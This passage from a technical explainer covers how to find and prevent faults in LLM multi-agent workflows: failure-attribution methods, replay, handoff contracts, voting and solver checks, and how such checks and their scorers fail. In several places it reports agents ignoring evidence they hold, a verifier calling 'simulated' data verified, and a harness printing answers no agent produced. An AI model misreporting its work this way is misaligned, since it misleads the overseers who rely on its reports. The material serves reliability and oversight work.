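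In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not use it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

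An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the wrong state and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, Magentic-One's orchestrator detected that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but it kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop later returned in a different form.

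Every run in the sample had failed, so these last figures cannot show how often agents recover from errors. If an agent had noticed an error and fully corrected it, the run would probably have succeeded and would not have been included in Who&When. Selecting only failed runs therefore almost guarantees the finding that no response removed the wrong state. Testing whether unused evidence distinguishes failures from successes would require reading successful runs in the same way.

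### Which controls would have reached the fault

Wang and colleagues also had the annotator list every control that could have both observed the fault and acted on the affected part of the system, then choose the most direct one.

| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the fault | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
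| Task contract set at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Policy on what agents may do | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests and known answers | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Keeping information flows separate | 4 (4%) | 1 |
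| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Several controls could often have caught the same fault, so the counts in the middle column add up to far more than 95. Provenance was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked the fabrications.

The last row seems to conflict with the finding that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. The likely explanation is that a checkpoint can't detect faults, so it helps only after something else has detected one. In 56 other runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again after the restore.

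Nobody has tried these controls on the 95 runs. The table records a language model's assessment of what would have helped, made with access to each full run and its outcome. A judge in a live workflow would have neither. It might miss evidence that looks obvious afterwards, much as the jury of OpenAI models accepted faulty security analyses even when it had the reference answers.

Wang and colleagues have no figures on how closely human annotators would agree with Claude. The best available check is the human labels in Who&When, which placed the fault within one step of where Claude did in 59% of runs. Some disagreement is expected because the human annotators and Claude were marking slightly different things. Wang and colleagues also write that they wouldn't be surprised if a human check changed some of the fault-type labels. The tasks were all question answering or programming in sandboxes,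 and in 92 of the 95 runs no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system. The sample therefore can't show how to recover from something like the renamed account.

### The answer that no agent wrote

In the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, the run had crashed, and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They used a text-matching program to search all 184 Who&When logs for this crash, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. The crash occurred in 26 of the 58 long runs (45%) and in none of the short ones. The harness supplied an answer in 25 of the 26.

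The human labels attribute 4 of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, mostly the web surfer. Those labels could be right, since a web surfer that found the right page early might have let the team finish before the crash. But a developer who relied on them would work on the web surfer and might never notice that the harness was inventing answers. At the investment firm, a similar fault could send a client a report after the Writer had crashed.

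This problem also affects research on automatic fault-finding, much of which uses Who&When as its test. A method can score well on these runs by blaming the web surfer, even though the final answer came from the harness.

### Asking a model to find the step

Finding faults by hand is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the 184 runs in Who&When, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could do this labelling, a task they call automated failure attribution.

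They first had to define the right answer. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The point where a failed run went wrong is the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. The agent that acted at that step counts as responsible.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model where a failed run went wrong. In the all-at-once method, the model gets the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. It has the outcome to work from, but must find one step in what may be a very long log.

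In the step-by-step method, the model reads the run one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. This keeps its attention on the current step, but the chance of a false alarm grows with each step it reads. If the decisive mistake is at step 20 and the model wrongly flags 5% of good steps, it has only about a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of reaching that step. It may also stop at a genuine mistake that the agents later corrected.

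In binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, the model reaches the correct step about 48% of the time, because it can't recover from choosing the wrong half.

With GPT-4o, all-at-once was the best of the three methods at finding the agent (about 54% right on average) but the worst at finding the step, where it did worse than random guessing on the short runs. Step-by-step was the best at finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time on average and used about five times as many tokens as all-at-once on the long runs. All three methods were close to 0% on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

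The methods did better in aggregate. Across the long runs, all three identified the web surfer as the agent that human annotators blamed most often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such totals are a better guide to improving a system than the individual results. The harness crashes are a reason to be careful with that advice, because the totals depend on the same human labels.

### How good are newer models?

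*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives scores for newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the step where a run went wrong from a direct prompt on the short runs, with 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best on the long runs, with 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent responsible, with 66.7% on the short runs and 82.1% on the long runs.

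These are large improvements on GPT-4o, but the test sets seem to have been small. Zheng and colleagues don't give the sizes in the main text, but all their percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of Who&When. That would make the best scores 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28. On that assumption, the 95% confidence intervals are about 40–64% and 24–58%. The ranking of the models also means little, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the decisive step in only one fewer short run than Terra. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. But the test didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which might have done better.

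Zheng and colleagues suggest that models often identify the faulty step internally but fail to name it. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the step from the activations of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But only the probe was trained on runs with the faulty step marked.

Some evidence suggests that such training matters a lot. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank steps using only the words and word fragments in each one. It found the right step in 37.5% of Who&When's short runs without using a language model. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning what a labelled mistake usually looks like, rather than from anything Qwen computed about the failure.

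Duan and colleagues also tested their program on a dataset of planted errors, where it found the right step 90.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% for natural failures in another dataset, TraceElephant. When they masked the content words in the runs with planted errors, the program still scored 86.8%, so it can hardly have been relying on the reasoning. Planted errors may differ in form from the text around them. A firm that tests a fault-finding tool on errors it planted should expect the tool to do much worse on real ones.

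A shortlist may be more useful than a single guess. On Who&When's short runs, the program's top three steps included the faulty one 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for three random steps.

### Following the error back through the run

A log lists steps in the order they happened, but it doesn't directly show which steps used information from which others. Some methods reconstruct these dependencies as a graph. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, EMFA.

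Applied to the firm's run, EMFA would start from the step where the wrong growth figure appears in the final report. It would draw an arrow from each step that produced information to each step that used it, then follow the arrows backwards from the report to the Analyst's 4.5% and the Researcher's 440. It would discard steps that didn't contribute to the report, such as a search for the company's address. A language model would then go through the remaining steps in order and mark where wrong information entered, where agents passed it on or changed it, and where they corrected it. EMFA looks for loops separately, because a team that repeats the same failed search may never pass on a wrong fact. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

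The table compares how often several methods found the right step in Who&When.

| Method | Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | GPT-4o | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Direct prompt | Best newer model for each set | 52.4% | 39.3% |

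The graph seems to help a lot. When Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the suspects directly from the log and kept the rest of the method the same, the scores fell to 29.4% and 19.0%. With the graph, an old model did roughly as well as newer ones with a plain prompt, although the last row probably covers only about half of the runs. None of these studies tested EMFA with the newest models, which would be the obvious next test.

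EMFA's lead over earlier graph methods is less certain. It beat the next best, CHIEF, by 3.45 percentage points on the long runs, or two runs out of 58. EMFA also follows rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between an agent that writes a bad plan and one that carries it out. These rules might partly help it match the labellers' habits.

### Running it again with the step corrected

*DoVer* (2025) tests each suspected cause more directly than EMFA, which only has a model judge whether a repair would have worked. DoVer edits the message or plan at the suspected step, resumes the run from there and checks the result. The firm could change 440 to 400 in the Researcher's notes and let the Analyst, Writer and Reviewer continue. DoVer requires detailed logs and a system that can restart from a saved point, and it relies on AI graders for some of its measures of progress.

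One successful rerun isn't strong evidence, because agents don't do the same thing every time. Suppose the Analyst can also search press releases. The firm repeats the rest of the run 20 times with the wrong figure, 440, and gets 6 correct reports. It then repeats it 20 times with the correct figure, 400, and gets 18. The correction raises the success rate from 30% to 90%, so the wrong figure clearly mattered. But a single rerun would have had a 30% chance of succeeding even without the correction.

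Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much replaying a failed run helps to locate the error. They built TraceElephant from 220 failed runs, each with a record of every agent's inputs and outputs and a runnable copy of the system. An agent that investigated the logs found the step where the run went wrong 30.3% of the time. When it could also restart the run to test its suspicions, it found the step 33.3% of the time, or in about seven more of the 220 runs.

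Complete records made a much bigger difference. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the same method found the right step only 17% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, because its logs contain only what the agents wrote. So a firm with a limited budget should probably save everything each agent receives before it builds a replay system, which would need those inputs anyway.

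Replay can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task, restored them and compared what happened next with the original runs. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add randomness. The snapshots' digital fingerprints matched those of the originals, but the restored runs still diverged in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

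The cause was the random-number generator that decided when a tool would fail. The snapshot didn't record the generator's position in its sequence, so a restored run had different tool failures from the original. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position, all 24 matched. Before this fix, the final scores hadn't changed and five copies restored from the same snapshot had always agreed with one another, so a developer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was accurate.

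They therefore want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to test the claim by editing that history and replaying the run, and to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original. An exact match may be impossible for a model that runs on a vendor's servers. In that case, they recommend repeating the runs and comparing how often each result occurs, as in the example with 20 runs of each kind.

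Editing the history may also leave some of the damage in place if the agent has already changed something else, such as the code it is working on. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents work on several bugs in a row. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier work had left it.

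Experiments like these can uncover causes that are hard to find by reading logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues showed models the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate of explicit correction was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim appeared to come from one of these other sources. The Researcher may therefore be less likely to question 440 in its own notes than the same number from another source.

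### Earliest fault, decisive step or point of no return

People disagree about where a run went wrong partly because they are looking for different things. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have rescued the run. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable, taking into account which agent was supposed to catch the error.

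In the firm's original workflow, the Researcher is responsible under all three definitions, provided the filing text it received was correct. The Researcher introduced the wrong figure, correcting it there would have fixed the report, and no later agent had the filing. Suppose the firm then gives the Reviewer the filing and tells it to check every figure, but the Reviewer still approves 4.5%. The Researcher is still responsible under the first two definitions. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the Reviewer is now responsible, because the run could have been saved until the Reviewer missed the error.

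The earliest fault and the decisive step can also differ. Wang and colleagues compared the earliest faults they located with the decisive steps labelled by humans in 88 Who&When runs. The two matched in 40 runs, and the earliest fault came before the labelled step in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. In the other 11 runs, the labelled step came first, mostly because it was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different mistake caused the failure.

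Some of these differences may arise because the definition of a decisive step is hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues write that, after the correction, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this also removes any unrelated later mistake, so the first mistake would almost always be decisive. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the corrected step. If the Researcher misreads 440 and the Writer separately names the wrong company, fixing either mistake alone still leaves a wrong report, so under Liao and colleagues' reading the run may have no decisive step. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs, so such runs are not rare.

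Even people who use the same definition don't always agree. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. Some of the model answers marked wrong in these tests may therefore be reasonable ones that the annotators decided against. Scores on Who&When and TraceElephant aren't directly comparable, because a method could name the Researcher on both and be right on only one.

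Which definition to use depends on what the firm wants to fix. The earliest fault is the most useful for preventing errors from entering the workflow, and the point of no return is the most useful for finding out whether the checks work. The firm should write its definition next to its failure counts. Otherwise, after it gives the Reviewer the filing, the counts may show a sudden rise in Reviewer failures even as fewer wrong reports reach clients.

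## Checks on steps and handoffs, and how to test them

Tracing a wrong figure after a client complains is slow, so the investment firm would rather stop it while the workflow is running. A check can cover a single message or the whole run so far, or it can repeat a step several times and compare the answers. Any of these checks can also stop a correct report, so the firm has to test its checks as well as its agents.

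### A log that programs can check

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a log format called the Message-Action Trace. Every step has a type, so a program can tell a message from a tool call, a memory write, a handoff or the end of the run. Each entry records which agent acted, what it did and what came back. It also includes the verdict of every contract that applied to the step, and provenance links that connect a claim to the table, document or tool result it came from.

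A contract is a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false. A step contract checks one log entry, for example to confirm that an agent has permission to use the tool it is calling. A trace contract checks the run so far, and can require that some agent ran a verification step shortly before any email went out. When a contract fails, the log entry shows the step, the agent and the severity, but the error may have begun earlier. If the Researcher's 440 passes every contract and the Writer's sentence is the first to fail one, the log will show the failure at the Writer's step.

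Paduraru and colleagues also define an unsupported-claim rate. A program or a model splits the final report into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one among the provenance links:

H = claims without sufficient evidence ÷ all claims

If 3 of a report's 20 claims are unsupported, it scores 15%. A companion measure counts only the unsupported claims that a later step relied on. Both depend on what counts as sufficient evidence, which might be decided by an exact match or by a language model. For example, the figure 440 would count as supported if its link led to a cell containing 440 and nobody checked which year the column was for.

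The framework detects loops with a progress function, Φ, which measures the remaining work. One version adds up the unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. If Φ never falls within a window of w steps and the run hasn't ended, the program reports that it is stuck. This could have caught the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply, if the harness had counted the question as an unresolved subtask.

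But Φ can fall without real progress. A retry adds one to Φ when it starts and subtracts one when it ends, so an agent that keeps repeating the same failed search lowers Φ at the end of each retry. A stricter rule would require Φ to reach a new minimum at least once every N steps.

The last part of the framework is a mediator between the agents and their tools. When an agent proposes an action, the mediator allows, rewrites or blocks it. Rewriting might remove personal data, reduce a value to a permitted limit, or turn the action into a request for human approval. At the firm, "send the report to the client" could become "put the report in the approval queue". The harness should then return the actual outcome to the agent, which may otherwise continue as if the client had the report.

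Paduraru and colleagues give precise definitions but report no full empirical study, so they offer no evidence yet of how many errors their framework would stop.

### Four contracts for the growth report

The firm could start with these four contracts.

| Contract | What the program reads | What happens if it fails | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure has a source | The Researcher's figures and the cells they cite | The figure goes back to the Researcher | A table that the conversion tool garbled |
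| A program redoes every calculation | The Analyst's inputs, formula and result | The calculation goes back to the Analyst | Correct arithmetic on a wrong input |
| The Reviewer sees the filings | The text the Reviewer received | The harness blocks the approval | A Reviewer that ignores the filing |
| The run stops after three retries at any handoff | A retry counter | A person takes over | Repetition that the harness doesn't count as a retry |

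The source contract should require the Researcher to give the item, period, unit and value, along with the page, row and column. A page number alone isn't enough, because 440 and 400 may be on the same page. The program then opens that cell and checks the number and headings against what the Researcher gave. If 440 is under the heading for a different year, the contract fails. But if the conversion tool merged two columns, the program would read the same garbled text as the Researcher and find nothing wrong. To catch that error, it needs to get the data another way, such as from the machine-readable figures that US-listed companies file with their reports.

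The calculation contract catches the run in which the Analyst divided 12 by 80 and called the result revenue growth. The program looks up 80, finds that the Researcher labelled it operating profit, and rejects the step even though 15% happens to be correct. The calculation contract wouldn't catch the other run, because (460 − 440) ÷ 440 is 4.5%, so the source contract has to catch that error.

A program can confirm that the Reviewer received the filing but not that the Reviewer used it, and agents in failed runs often ignore contradicting evidence they already have. A stronger check would have the Reviewer extract last year's revenue from the filing before seeing the draft. A program could then compare that figure with the one in the draft.

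The retry contract also has to specify what the harness returns when it reaches the retry limit. "No report" is a safe answer, unlike the invented answers in the crashed Magentic-One runs.

The firm should keep these contracts in the harness rather than rely on agents to pass them along in words. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a constraint when one agent reviews a task and hands it to another to carry out. With extended reasoning switched off, the constraint lost its force in 2.9% of episodes with GPT-5.4 and 70.4% with a model listed as DS-V4-Pro. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from only 68 episodes, but the difference between the models is large enough that a firm can't assume its own agents preserve a rule.

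### Rules about the order of steps

Some rules concern what must happen before or after something else. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which expresses such rules in temporal logic. For example, the firm might require that whenever a gate flags a figure, an agent eventually corrects it:

G(flagged → F corrected)

G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". ContrAgent turns the formula into a state machine, a small program that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each action. It can use the same state machine to block actions during a run or to score old logs.

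This rule has a weakness as a live check. After a flag, a later correction could still satisfy the rule, so ContrAgent lets the run continue and reports a failure only if the run ends without the correction. By then the Writer may have used the wrong figure. To prevent that, the firm needs a rule that a single action can permanently break, such as "the Writer never receives a figure with an open flag".

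ContrAgent's rules combine simple tests of things like tool names, arguments, results, permissions and counters. They can test whether a footnote contains the word "restated", but not whether the Analyst understood it. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary temporal logic cannot calculate a rate over a moving window, so a rule such as "at most 1% of the last 1,000 alarms were false" needs a more expressive language.

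Xiao and colleagues found that ContrAgent was competitive with AI graders and other safeguards on four benchmarks. Its checks were also orders of magnitude faster because they don't use a language model.

### Voting on each step

Contracts require someone to write down what a correct step looks like. Voting avoids this by running the same step several times and accepting an answer once enough runs agree on it.

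*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

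Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The harness discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. It kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same alternative, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is

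P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999, a single vote per step gives almost no chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three, which MAKER used, raises it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

The formula assumes that the votes on a step are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found some support for this when they ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, before they removed the suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

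Voting can lower accuracy on a step that is hard for every voter. If the model picks the right column only 40% of the time because of a confusing table header, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right answer to 23%, whatever the average accuracy of the other steps.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and every position has one correct next move. The firm could use voting to identify which cell holds last year's revenue, but not for the Writer's paragraphs, which can be worded in many acceptable ways.

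### A defect rate from a formula

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) try to extend voting to ordinary business tasks. Their system gives each small task to several models and groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. It measures similarity with a text-embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers. This could also group answers that disagree, because "revenue grew by 15%" and "revenue grew by 4.5%" are very similar sentences. A firm that uses voting to check figures should compare the figures directly.

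For n independent agents that are each wrong with probability p, the chance that most are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents from n. With a 5% error rate, five agents give about 0.12%. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 agents, which matches the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing.

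That result is much weaker than it looks, because the appendix predicts the error rates from the formula instead of counting observed errors. The formula also gives about 1 error per million for 13 agents, not 3.4. To demonstrate a rate of 3.4 per million by testing, the researchers would have needed about 880,000 correct answers in a row.

Correlated errors make a bigger difference. Patel and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and give this upper bound on the error rate:

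P ≤ (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρp

Here ρ is the correlation and P₀ is the rate with independent agents. For ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the bound is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the bound doesn't support a claim of 3.4 per million. The paper puts the largest tolerable correlation at about 0.99 for a similar panel of 11 agents, but solving the bound for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

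Voting can still help the firm, especially across different models. It removes occasional slips, and a split vote is a good reason to ask a person. But the firm should measure the error rate that remains after voting, using filings with known answers.

### Translating a step into logic

A formal check asks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A language model or an ordinary program translates the reasoning step into logic, and a solver then searches for values that make all the statements true. The Analyst's calculation might become:

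current = 460
prior = 400
growth = (current − prior) / prior
growth ≠ 0.15

The last line is the negation of the Analyst's conclusion. If the solver proves that no values satisfy all four lines, the conclusion follows from the other three. If it finds values that do, they are a counterexample.

The translation is usually the weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the original meaning. A growth rate should be easier to translate, but a mistake may be hard to notice because the solver's output looks the same whether or not the translation is right.

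If the translator mislabels 92 and 80 as revenue, the solver will correctly confirm that 15% growth follows, but its proof will rest on figures from the wrong row of the filing.

Contradictory premises are another problem. If the translation contains both "prior = 400" and "prior = 440", no values can satisfy it, so the solver will appear to prove that growth was 15%, or 4.5%, or anything else. The harness should therefore test whether the premises can all be true together before it tests the conclusion.

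The firm could avoid much of the translation risk by having the Analyst fill in fixed fields and using ordinary code to turn them into logic. For a single growth rate, a solver does little more than repeat the calculation. It is more useful when many conditions interact, such as a client's rules on which companies, currencies and periods a report may compare.

*Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-C, a system that uses a solver to enforce rules while a model generates its actions. Agent-C achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline benchmarks, which means the agent followed the rules as encoded. Somebody still has to check that the encoded rules match the intended ones.

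### What each component may assume

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a guarantee that applies only under a stated condition. For example, the Analyst's contract might guarantee that the growth rate is correct to within 0.1 percentage points if every input matches the filing for the stated item and year.

When the Researcher hands over 440, the condition is false, so the Analyst hasn't broken its contract by producing 4.5%. The Researcher has broken the contract that was supposed to make the condition true. ContrAgent's verdicts distinguish these cases, which helps a developer decide which component to fix.

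The contracts fit together only if each component's promise is strong enough to meet the next one's condition. A Researcher that promises only that "every figure appears in the filing" doesn't meet the Analyst's condition, because a figure could come from the wrong year.

Promises about language models hold only with some probability. If component i keeps its promise with probability pᵢ, then

P(all promises hold) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)

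A workflow of four components that are each 99.5% reliable is at least 98% reliable, however their failures are related. To claim 99% for the whole workflow, the firm could allow each component a failure rate of 0.25%. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 tests per component with no failures.

The chain rule gives an exact answer. For three components it is

P = P(R) × P(A given R) × P(W given R and A)

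where R, A and W mean that the Researcher, Analyst and Writer kept their promises. The firm could estimate the later terms by giving the Analyst and Writer inputs that it knows to be correct. If the three values are 99.5%, 99.9% and 99.8%, the result is about 99.2%. The test inputs have to resemble the ones that arrive in real runs, or the estimates won't carry over.

Bensalem and colleagues use this rule to combine three layers of checks on a single agent, such as a care robot. One layer checks the plan against instructions and policy, another checks that the robot is certified for its current surroundings, and the third controls its movements. They argue that no single layer can do all three jobs, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time.

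One of their formulas is wrong and can overstate how safe the system is. They take the lower bound above, add the probability that both layers fail for each pair of layers, and present the result as another lower bound. Suppose three layers always fail together, in one run out of ten. The system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives a lower bound of 100%.

When components fail on the same runs, this can help or hurt, depending on how the firm uses them. Such failures spoil fewer runs than failures spread over different runs if every component has to work, but they let more errors through if one gate is there to catch what another misses, as with the overlapping gates in *The Hallucination Snowball*.

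Bensalem and colleagues regard several problems as unsolved. The steps in a run aren't independent samples, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. The probabilities have to be measured again whenever the vendor changes the model. The architecture also covers only single agents, so it doesn't address the risk of one agent misleading another.

### A gate that stopped the wrong runs

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested contracts at handoffs in six simulated business workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The gates that checked the contracts used no language model. In one demonstration, a pricing agent gave a 40% discount when the contract allowed 10%. The gate rejected the invoice, but the workflow without a gate issued it because the arithmetic was correct.

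In the main experiment, Elina planted errors in the data and compared runs with and without gates, using a score based on seven fixed checks. The original version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows. Elina later found that the scoring programs for three of them had given full marks to any run that stopped early, whether or not the gate had found the planted error. The table shows the change in score from adding gates, as first published and after two kinds of correction.

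| Workflow | Originally published | Leaving out unexplained halts | Counting unexplained halts as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to invoice | +26.5% | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | +12.4% | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | +3.8% | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Business process discovery | +7.7% | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | +10.7% | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | +2.9% | +19.1% | −21.1% |

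The column that excludes unexplained halts overstates how well the gates work, because it leaves out most of their errors. In hospital triage, that exclusion left only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. The last column is closer to what an unattended workflow would deliver, but it understates performance if somebody can restart a halted run.

Elina reviewed all 94 halts by hand and found that 35 (37%) were false alarms caused by faults in the gates. These false alarms stopped about one in five of the 174 runs with gates. Some rules checked the wrong part of the data. Elina also warns against comparisons that treat a reordered list as a change in its contents.

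Even the positive scores don't measure how often the workflow delivered a correct document, because a justified halt earned full marks without producing one. Halts also explain the reported savings of 17–53% in model costs, because runs that stopped early made fewer calls.

Gates stopped wrong discounts, tax treatments and patient identities that agents would otherwise have passed on, so these results aren't evidence against contracts in general. But a gate is software with its own bugs, and the program that scores it can have bugs too.

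### Testing with scripted models

The easiest way to test a gate is to replace the model before it with a mock, a small program that returns a prepared answer. The firm could have a mock Researcher send 440 with the wrong column heading and confirm that the gate rejects it. The firm could then have the mock send the correct 400 and confirm that the gate lets it through. These tests take almost no time and give the same result on every run.

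*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind at BMW and Amazon Web Services. One test asks a driver-assistance agent to change a customer's phone number, then searches the log for a call to the right tool with the right number. The test doesn't check the wording of the agent's reply, so the developers can translate the request and reuse the test in another language. In another test, a mock guides the start of a conversation, then a real model takes over and has to book an appointment for winter tyres.

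Kohl and colleagues found that such tests made faults easier to locate, but they didn't compare the results with development without the tests. Mocks also leave out the behaviour that is hardest to predict. A mocked test can show that the gate returns 440 to the Researcher, but checking whether the Researcher then finds 400 or sends 440 again requires a real model.

For tests with real models, *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining how much variation is acceptable instead of requiring identical runs. The firm might accept any wording and any order of searches, as long as the figure, source and calculation are correct.

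### Replaying old runs

When a test finds a failure, the firm should save what is needed to reproduce it. Paduraru and colleagues list the random seed, the tool outputs, the retrieved documents and the schedule of planted faults as items to save. A developer can then repeat the run after each change to a prompt, model or contract. They also define a regression rate, which is the share of tasks that passed before a change and fail after it.

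The simplest replay sends saved messages through a new version of the gate, with no agents running. Elina used this to check the repairs to the faulty gates, but had not yet repeated the experiment with live models. This kind of replay can show that the new gate accepts a message the old one wrongly rejected, but not what the agents would have done next. To find that out, the developer has to continue the run from the handoff, several times if the model's answers vary. As with replays used to find the cause of a failure, a missing piece of saved state can make the replay differ from the original run.

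### Small changes and planted faults

The firm can also test whether small changes to an input alter the result when they shouldn't. For example, it could rename "revenue" as "net sales", swap two columns or add an unrelated table, and the calculated growth should still be 15%.

Paduraru and colleagues turn this into a search for the smallest change that breaks a contract. They measure the size of a change by how many tokens it alters, how many tool faults it triggers and how far it distorts the tools' responses. Limiting the total size lets a program try many combinations of changes while keeping them realistic. The firm should check the final answer as well as the contracts, because the most worrying result is a wrong report that passes every contract.

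Planted faults test what happens when something around the agents goes wrong. The firm could plant these:

- In the tools, it could merge two columns during conversion or make a search time out.
- In retrieval, it could return last year's filing in place of this year's.
- In shared memory, it could insert "last year's revenue: $440 million" without a source.

Paduraru and colleagues count a fault as contained only if the system detects it within a set number of steps and responds within a further set number. The final output must also satisfy the relevant contracts, so a run that logs a timeout and then invents a figure fails the test.

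The firm also needs to run the same tests without planted faults to learn how often its gates stop good work. It needs enough tests, because a gate that catches 30 out of 30 planted faults could still miss almost 1 in 10. Since planted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones, the firm should add copies of mistakes its agents have made.

### Detection, delay and unfinished work

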